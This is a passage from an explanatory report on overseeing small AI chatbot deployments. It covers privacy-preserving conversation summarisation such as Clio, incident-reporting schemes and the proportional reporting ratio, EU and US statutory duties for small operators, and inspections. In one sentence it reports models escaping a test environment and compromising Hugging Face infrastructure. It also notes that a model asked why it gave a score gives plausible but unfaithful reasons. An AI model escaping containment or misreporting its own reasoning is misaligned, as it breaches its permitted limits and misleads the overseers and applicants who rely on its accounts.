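All of these methods require a person or program to link a fault to a particular bot. A platform can also summarise conversations in bulk, so that analysts see patterns without seeing who said what. The best-documented system for this is Clio, which Anthropic built for Claude conversations and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues describe these main steps:

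1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. The system converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
3. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
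5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, where random guessing would get 5% right. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. They suspect part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations. When people checked groups of real conversations, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong where Clio had put them.

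The paper also measured privacy, using a model as the auditor. About 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% after the first summary and none of the final descriptions.

The method is cheap. At 2024 prices, it cost an estimated $48.81 to summarise 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The example pool has longer conversations and would cost about $2,200 a month at the same prices, or 22 cents per deployment.

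Its main weakness for low-traffic deployments is the minimum group size. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) included a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. A lone faulty shop has 1.5 bad conversations a month, so it would take ten months to reach 15, and it would still miss the five-account minimum because they would all come through one operator's account. The faulty retail template produces 180 bad conversations a month across 120 shops, which easily meets both minimums. These summaries can therefore reveal shared faults but not isolated ones. Tamkin and colleagues count information that identifies a 15-person business as private, so a description that pointed to the bicycle shop would be a privacy failure. They also say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of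 extreme misuse.

Anthropic's solution is to run the system differently when looking for misuse. Safety runs have no minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see the results, and people investigate before taking action. One run uncovered a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. A chatbot builder could divide access similarly, giving summaries to its analysts and flags for individual bots to its review desk.

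Even a shared fault won't show up unless the system extracts the right detail from each conversation. If it groups conversations by what the customer wanted, promises of sixty days will end up in the same group as correct answers about returns. The builder would have to set it to extract the number of days the bot promised and compare that number with each shop's policy.

The wording of such questions caused problems when Anthropic let outside researchers use the system in 2026. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly phrased question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The researchers first tested their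 questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude data.

Questions about faults are especially risky. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where the assistant behaved well. The remedy is to offer "nothing notable" as an answer. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgements about a model's behaviour. Anthropic also advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and the weighted random sample is better for that purpose.

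The pilot did not include business customers' traffic, where most shop bots would be. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers traffic from companies that connect directly to its models, but reports it as monthly totals.

Minimum sizes will probably rise. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in response. It also notes that small numbers can sometimes be recovered by subtraction. If 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration.

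Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that someone who added specially written conversations to a copy of Clio could sometimes recover private details from its summaries. Anthropic considers this possible but impractical on the live system. Annamalai and colleagues want formal privacy guarantees. The usual one is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the results would be nearly as likely if any one record were missing. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private system for summarising chatbot conversations. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that *Urania*'s guarantee protects one conversation, not everything a user has said, and offers a method that limits how much each user can contribute to the totals.

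Suppose the chatbot builder used such a limit to protect whole shops and counted at most five false promises from each. With a standard privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise would change the total by about five on average. The template's 180 false promises would still stand out, but one or two from a single shop would be hidden by the noise. No method can avoid this, because the guarantee means nobody can tell from the results whether a particular shop was in the data.

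Separate organisations can also pool totals without sharing their logs. *Federated KPI Aggregation with Local Privacy Constraints and Coordinated OLAP Roll-Ups* (2026) describes a method in which each site checks the size of its smallest group, and a coordinator looks for categories broad enough for every site to meet a minimum group size. In an example with three sites and a minimum of ten records, grouping people by city and exact age left one site with a group of four, and only region and decade of age worked for every site. The second site could have released the finest grouping by itself, so it lost detail by joining.

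The letting agency could take part in such a scheme without handing over its tenants' letters, even if it ran its model on its own computer. But it might have only three or four letters a month on any one subject, too few to meet a minimum of ten. The other participants would then have to accept very broad categories or leave the agency out.

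## Sharing incident reports across operators

A rare fault looks like bad luck to each person who encounters it. Suppose several chatbot builders offer the same repair-booking template, and it books the customer in for the wrong week in one conversation out of 9,000. The owner of a bicycle shop with 3,600 conversations a year would see this about once every two and a half years, apologise and forget about it. If 1,000 shops of this size use the template, the error happens 400 times a year. Each builder sees, at most, the errors that affect its own customers, and the shop owners have no reason to discuss them with each other.

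### From one report to a warning

The owner's first report should take a few minutes to write and cover what the bot did, when, which template it uses, and what harm followed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, and having the reporter mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports can add detail under the same case number.

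Investigating an incident that involves an agent takes more evidence, because the cause may lie outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a support agent that looks up each customer's orders and falls back on generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests. A shop owner would notice only that the advice was sometimes poor. Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. For a small shop, the platform would have to keep and share these records.

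Whoever runs the scheme then removes the names of the shop and the customer, along with other identifying details, such as being the only bicycle shop in a small town. They keep the template and model version so that software can group reports that share a component. When a group looks unusual, an analyst reproduces the fault, tells the template's maker, and has each builder warn every shop that uses the template.

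The warning should include a test question that triggers the fault. Owners can try it on their own bots, and the builders can rerun it to confirm that their fix worked. This confirmation will often fail for self-hosted models, since few people who run them install updates.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many patients had the same effect and never mentioned it. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), gets around this by comparing reports with other reports:

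PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

For the booking template, the four counts might be:

| | Reports of wrong-week bookings | Reports of any other fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bots using the template | a = 8 | b = 12 |
| All other bots | c = 20 | d = 380 |

Wrong-week bookings make up 8 of the 20 reports about the template (40%) and 20 of the 400 reports about other bots (5%), so the PRR is 8. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The minimum number of reports matters because a single wrong-week booking among only two reports about the template would give a ratio of 10.

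The comparison should also exclude reports about bots that take no bookings, because those bots can't make booking errors. If only 200 of the 400 other reports concern booking bots, the fair comparison is 40% against 10%, and the ratio falls to 4.

The next table starts from the original counts and changes only what people report. The bots behave the same throughout.

| What changes | a | b | c | d | PRR |
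| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 12 | 20 | 380 | 8.0 |
| A news story names the template, and its users report wrong-week bookings three times as often | 24 | 12 | 20 | 380 | 13.3 |
| A news story describes the fault without naming a template, and everyone reports it three times as often | 24 | 12 | 60 | 380 | 4.9 |
| The template's users report every kind of fault five times as often | 40 | 60 | 20 | 380 | 8.0 |
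| The template's users also send in 180 complaints about its colour scheme | 8 | 192 | 20 | 380 | 0.8 |

Publicity can push the ratio up or down, depending on who reads the story. The ratio is little affected when one group of users reports everything more often, which is its main advantage over a raw count. But a template that really was five times worse in every respect would produce the same counts, so it could have a PRR of 1 for each fault. The colour complaints are the most damaging distortion here because they completely hide a real problem. A high ratio is a reason for an analyst to test the template, but a low ratio doesn't rule out a fault.

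### Who has to report today

No law would make the bicycle shop report a wrong-week booking. The main duties fall on other companies and cover much more serious harm.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Already applies |
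| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, who train the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | Already applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses don't count. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, providers of high-risk systems have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else.

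Article 73 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that this summer's amendments kept that date, the Act's general start date, except for provisions with dates of their own, and Article 73 isn't one of those. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The law firm Pinsent Masons accordingly listed incident reporting among the delayed duties. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* went online.

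The Article 55 duty has led to at least one disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York adopted the same definition after dropping a draft that required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither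 state requires the reports to be made public. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China as having it, because providers of generative AI there must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content.

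Security law separately requires makers of digital products to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, this duty has applied since 11 September 2026. It does not cover a mistake like a booking made for the wrong week.

Most small deployments therefore fall outside these laws, both because of who runs them and because each failure does too little harm. The second reason would still apply if the laws covered every operator. In the example pool, 200 faulty bots do $3.6 million of harm a year, but each failure does only $1,000 of harm, which no regulator would call serious. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm one model does across many separate deployments.

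### Voluntary channels

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC or the AI Vulnerability Database. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Some AI developers also take reports directly. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that six explicitly described a reporting channel. Those channels are of little use for reporting a fault in a booking template that the developer didn't make.

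Nobody seems to have measured how many small operators use these databases, but there are reasons to expect very few. The shop's owner would have to know that the database exists, believe that a single wrong booking belongs in it, and want the shop's name connected with the incident. Customers are unlikely to report the booking to a database either. They would probably complain to the shop, and the report would go no further. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority.

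Losing these complaints matters because automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

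Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details and returns the slip with the reporter's name on it without keeping a copy. The FAA, which regulates these workers, can't use the reports to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names included.

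Reporters also get something in return. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA had found no violation by the same person in the previous five years.
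- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, 8,846 reports led to 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 246 reports.

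The evidence that ASRS made flying safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight, and with a part in the origins of collision-warning systems. But NASA runs the scheme, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The reports seem to have revealed hazards that other sources missed, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many lives they saved.

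A mandatory scheme has better evidence on outcomes. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Those laws may have worked by scaring companies into improving their security, whereas ASRS depends on people feeling safe enough to report. Wei and Heim found that schemes rarely manage both to deter companies and to make reporters feel safe.

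Copying the aviation model has not always worked. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport in January 2025, the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there but had not acted in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* cites testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

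### Liability, paperwork and trivial reports

Pilots report incidents partly to protect their licences, but the bicycle shop's owner has no licence to lose. The most likely threat to the owner is a claim from a customer, which no regulator can waive. According to a US government filing on omb.report, ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, so fifty years of aviation experience is little guide to how a firm would weigh the risk of reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company dealing with the Commission, but it doesn't stop a customer from suing. NASA's practice of returning the name slip offers more protection, because an organisation can't hand over a name it no longer has. The owner could still use the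 case number to send updates.

The lack of staff is easier to solve. A language model could draft the report from the conversation and the bot's inventory entry, and the owner would then correct and send it. At the Claude Sonnet prices used earlier, reading 2,500 tokens and writing 300 would cost about one cent. The draft may present a guess about the cause as fact, so the form should keep evidence from the log separate from the model's guesses.

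Better still, the platform could report for everyone. Aviation has a precedent, since the FAA lets organisations send copies of their internal reports straight to NASA. In the example pool, the review desk would confirm about 270 bad conversations a month. If 120 shops have the same leftover sentence about returns, the builder can describe it in one report and state how many shops it affects. The other 80 faulty bots need at most one report each, so the whole pool produces no more than 81 reports, plus updates, and no shop owner has to write any of them. (Anyone calculating a PRR would then have to decide whether that first report counts as one or as 120.)

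Merging duplicates also reduces the number of trivial reports, though some, such as complaints about colour schemes, will still get through. It is better to filter these out by type than by severity, so that a booking made for the wrong week still counts even if the customer spotted the error in time. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a scheme that accepted only serious cases would discard most of its warnings. Software can do most of this sorting, while an analyst checks a sample of the reports it sets aside and immediately reads any report of serious harm.

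Even with automated platform reporting, a builder that wrote the faulty template has the same motive to discourage reports as the managers whose facility looked bad when incidents were reported. Removing the shop's name from a report doesn't hide the builder's. Shop owners and customers therefore also need a way to report directly to the scheme. If several of them describe a fault that the builder has never mentioned, the scheme should ask the builder why.

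## Statutory duties of small operators

The incident-reporting laws rarely apply to small operators, but other duties in the same statutes sometimes do, depending mainly on the deployment's purpose. Some laws also ease the rules for small firms. Few laws base duties on the number of users, and those that do usually set thresholds that only very large services meet. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms, for instance, start at 45 million monthly users.

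Three hypothetical businesses illustrate the effect. A hair salon uses a chatbot to book appointments. A recruitment firm with twelve employees has fine-tuned an open-weight model to score CVs and uses it on 2,000 applicants a year. A letting agency uses an internal tool to summarise repair reports and draft letters.

| | Salon's booking bot | Recruiter's CV screener | Letting agency's document assistant |
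| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Customers must know it is AI; staff need some AI literacy | High-risk, with a provider's full duties from 2 December 2027 | Staff need some AI literacy |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Outside | Notices, explanations, human review and records from 1 January 2027 | Outside |
| Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| New York City's hiring law | Outside | Yearly bias audit and notice to applicants | Outside |

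### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The recruiter's screener is therefore high-risk even though only a dozen people use it. Booking haircuts and summarising repair reports aren't on the list.

An operator of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the system, and check that the data it enters suit the system's purpose. It must also watch for problems, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for these duties and for incident reporting in listed uses such as hiring.

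A system already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If a vendor has sold one copy by then, new copies of the same design are exempt too. A recruiter that switches on its screener in November 2027 and never changes it might stay outside the rules permanently. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. The exemption gives operators an incentive to leave systems unchanged, which is strange because a neglected model is more likely to need checking than a maintained one. The amendment also doesn't settle whether retraining on newer CVs counts as a significant change.

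A provider can declare that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a CV screener does when it scores applicants. Providers that use the exception must still enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but the adopted regulation keeps it and removes from the form only the summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. The provider must still write down its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

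### When an operator becomes a provider

The recruiter has more duties than a firm that rents a finished screener. Under the AI Act, an operator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The recruiter turned a general model into a CV screener, so it is the provider even if no other firm uses the screener. It must manage the screener's risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess the screener against the Act's requirements, and register it.

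Under the amended Act, the original provider of a converted system must supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and providers have an obvious reason to include it.

Fine-tuning can also make a firm the provider of a general-purpose model, which brings a separate set of duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A common approximation is

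training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. If the recruiter trains on 5,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, that is 15 million tokens, about one 330,000th of the threshold. If a firm can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. If the recruiter's model has 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning it would use about one 46,000th of that.

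Small operators can therefore ignore this threshold. But the recruiter still has its duties as provider of the screener, because those apply regardless of the amount of computing.

### Chatbot notices, AI literacy and relief for size

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers in the EU must design their systems so that people can tell they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. A salon's chatbot builder should therefore supply the notice, and the salon should leave it on. A salon that pays a developer to make a bot and launches it under its own name may itself be the provider.

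All three businesses also have a duty concerning AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use. The original Act required operators to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The salon could probably comply by showing the receptionist what the bot gets wrong and how to switch it off. The Commission must publish practical examples, which should help firms without a lawyer.

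Relief for smaller firms mostly concerns providers and fines. Firms with fewer than 250 employees, and now mid-sized firms with fewer than 750, can use a simplified form for technical documentation if they also stay within financial limits. Both groups can keep their quality management proportionate to their size. Firms with fewer than 250 employees can simplify parts of it further if they have no partner or linked companies.

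For most breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the recruiter's turnover is €1.5 million, its fine can't exceed €45,000. The lower maximum doesn't remove any duties from a firm that only operates a high-risk system. A two-person agency that rents a screener has to find someone to oversee it, just as a bank does.

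### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act partly exempted operators with fewer than 50 employees, provided that they didn't train the system on their own data. In May 2026, before that act took effect, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it. The signed text contains no exemption based on employees, revenue or number of decisions. Law-firm accounts conflict on whether the earlier exemption survived, but the National Law Review correctly reported that it had not.

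The new act starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the legislature left out the earlier act's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The recruiter's main remaining duties are to:

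- tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, for which a prominent notice beside the application form is enough;
- within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and how to find out more;
- on request, explain how to correct wrong personal data, and offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision;
- keep records for three years.

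The act requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. A small firm might be able to argue that it can't review every rejection, which would work somewhat like an exemption for small firms.

Colorado treats the recruiter only as an operator, while the EU also treats it as a provider. The Colorado act's duties for developers don't apply to a firm that builds a tool for internal use and doesn't make it available to anyone else for such decisions. If the recruiter licensed its screener to another agency, it would have to supply documentation and announce important updates.

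The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would add detail to these duties. The recruiter would have to give specific reasons, disclose any score it relied on, and identify the personal data behind it. In one example, an employer interviews 10 of 87 applicants and notifies the other 77. At that ratio, the recruiter would send about 1,770 notices a year to its 2,000 applicants. Software could write and send them if it has accurate reasons to include.

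Under the draft, an operator is in breach if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a rejection. If the recruiter asks a language model why it gave a CV 62 points, the model will produce a plausible answer that may have little to do with how it arrived at the score. A safer design would have the model extract a few facts, such as licences and years of experience, and leave the scoring to a formula that a person can check.

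Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the proposed rules would create more work than the statutes suggest. The details may change, since the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page listed a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October.

Neither of the other two businesses has to do any of this. The act excludes routine scheduling, and haircuts aren't among the fields it covers. The act covers housing but excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, draft or organise information for human review. The letting agency would lose that exclusion if its staff began asking the assistant which of five applicants would make the best tenant. This could happen without any engineering change, so the agency's duties could change without its owner noticing.

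The second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. As summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), it applies to publicly accessible AI that primarily simulates human conversation. Operators must disclose that it is AI, estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. They must also report to the attorney general every year.

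These duties, which would be heavy for a salon, probably don't apply to one. The summary by BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists exceptions for commerce-related assistance and for narrowly focused bots that avoid sexual content and self-harm. The legislature's shorter summary omits both exceptions, so a salon should check the wording before relying on either. The draft rules also exclude the letting agency's assistant, because it is an internal workforce tool behind a login. The duties are more likely to apply to a small charity's support bot like Tessa, because its users may well bring up self-harm.

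### New York City and Illinois

New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, do not exempt small firms. An employer or employment agency that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. If the recruiter fills jobs in the city, its screener needs this audit.

An audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. With only 2,000 applicants a year spread over many groups, some of the comparisons would include only a handful of people. The city lets employers that use the same tool combine their data for one audit, as long as each contributes its own records. The recruiter can't do this because no other employer uses its fine-tuned model.

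An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to give notice when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The state's general definition of an employer includes anyone with at least one employee. The law would apply to a salon that used AI to choose a new stylist, but not to its use of a bot to book appointments.

### Whether to exempt small firms

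Fixed costs are the main argument for an exemption. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. An operator would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The recruiter is both provider and operator, so it would spend €14,000 to €22,500 in its first year, or €7 to €11 per applicant.

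The Commission assumed a system worth about €170,000. The computing for the recruiter's fine-tune might have cost only a few hundred euros, but it doesn't need proportionally less documentation. A firm with no quality management system would have to spend much more, because a study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, far more than a twelve-person firm could spend on a screener. The amended Act's simplified version could cost much less, but how much less will depend on guidelines that the Commission has yet to develop.

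Large vendors can spread the same costs over many customers. With 500 customers, the provider's €9,000 to €14,500 for compliance and verification comes to €18 to €29 each. The recruiter would therefore probably give up its own model and rent one. That would reduce competition among makers of screeners, which is a loss. But it might also improve oversight, because an inspector or auditor could check one system on behalf of 500 firms.

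The argument against exempting small operators is that harm depends on what a system does and how often. An applicant whom a faulty screener rejects loses the same job whatever the recruiter's size. Headcount is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. A 50-employee threshold would exempt a twelve-person recruiter that screens 2,000 applicants a year but cover a 400-worker factory that screens 100. AI makes headcount an even poorer guide because it lets a few people process far more applications.

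A threshold based on the number of decisions would follow harm more closely, but it would still exempt small operators who together affect many people. If a law exempted anyone who screened fewer than 5,000 people a year, 500 recruiters with 2,000 applicants each could avoid it while deciding on a million applications between them.

It seems better to reduce the paperwork for small firms and keep the duties that affected people depend on: a notice, a true reason for the decision, and a person who can reverse it. Colorado's act comes fairly close to this. The EU has also reduced paperwork for small providers, but the recruiter would still have a provider's duties for a tool only it uses.

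### Complaints and inspections

Regulators learn of breaches through complaints and through targeted or random inspections. Complaints cost regulators the least, but rejected applicants rarely know that software led to the rejection, let alone that a required notice was missing. A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible New York City agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

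Only Colorado's attorney general will be able to enforce SB 26-189. Applicants can't sue under it, though they keep their rights under other laws. If a breach can be fixed, the attorney general must give the firm 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030.

The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about 800 hours a year, enough for 200 four-hour inspections if the employee did nothing else. With 10,000 deployments, each would be inspected about once in 50 years. In its fiscal note for the Chatbot Safety Act, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) forecasts no extra staff or spending.

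Targeted inspection makes better use of those hours. Colorado requires developers of covered tools to notify every operator of important updates, so each vendor needs a list of its customers. The attorney general could examine a widely used screener first, then visit a few firms that use it. The EU database will list high-risk systems and their providers but not the private firms that operate them, so authorities there would also have to start with the vendor. But targeted visits, like flagged conversations, can't show how common breaches are overall.

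American medical laboratories that perform only simple, low-risk tests can hold a federal certificate of waiver. According to the professional association ADLM, they describe their tests on a form, pay $180 every two years and must follow the test manufacturers' instructions. They are exempt from the federal requirements on staff qualifications and quality control, and inspectors don't visit them routinely but can respond to complaints. They make up 80% of laboratories under the federal programme, according to a chart in *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023) from CMS, the agency that runs the programme.

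Around 2000, inspectors visited a random sample of 200 laboratories in Colorado and Ohio that held either a certificate of waiver or a related certificate for simple microscope work. In a 2002 letter, CMS reported significant quality or certification problems in more than half of them. According to *CLIA Enrollment and Certification*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), about half of the laboratories weren't following the manufacturer's instructions, had no instructions on site, or were running tests without authorisation.

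CMS then arranged visits to about 460 laboratories in eight more states. Of these, 32% lacked the current instructions and 32% skipped required quality control. These figures show that an exemption from routine inspection can hide widespread failure to follow even simple rules, though they are more than twenty years old and don't measure how many patients received a wrong result.

The first survey also shows how much a regulator can learn from a few visits. With a random sample of 200, a finding of 50% is accurate to within about seven percentage points, regardless of the total number of laboratories. Colorado's 0.4 of an employee could in principle produce an equally accurate estimate for CV screeners within a year. An inspector could ask the recruiter for its instructions, the name of the person who reviews rejections, and the last ten notices it sent.

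Random visits are less useful for deterring neglect. CMS decided to visit 2% of waived laboratories each year. If an EU authority visited the same share of recruiters, a recruiter who saved €5,000 a year by neglecting human oversight could expect to profit unless the fine was above €250,000. This recruiter's maximum fine is €45,000, so the authority would have to visit about one recruiter in nine every year, and impose the maximum each time it found neglect, to make neglect unprofitable. In Colorado, a firm that hadn't knowingly broken the law could usually avoid a fine by fixing the problem within 60 days.

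CMS inspectors used their visits to teach, leaving behind a guide to good laboratory practice. According to CMS's *Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project*, preliminary follow-up data indicated that this education worked. An AI inspector could also teach operators who didn't know the rules, as long as there was a list to choose them from. Every waived laboratory is on a list because it had to apply for its certificate, but no government has a similar list that includes the salon and the letting agency.

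## Liability, insurance and certification

Regulators can inspect only the businesses they know about, but a customer who loses money because of a chatbot's false promise knows which business was using it. Laws on negligence and misleading trade practices often let that customer claim against the business even if no AI statute applies. In principle, the risk of such claims can lead insurers and certifiers to set checks that operators have to pass.

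### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week of the first booking, and did not get the reduction.

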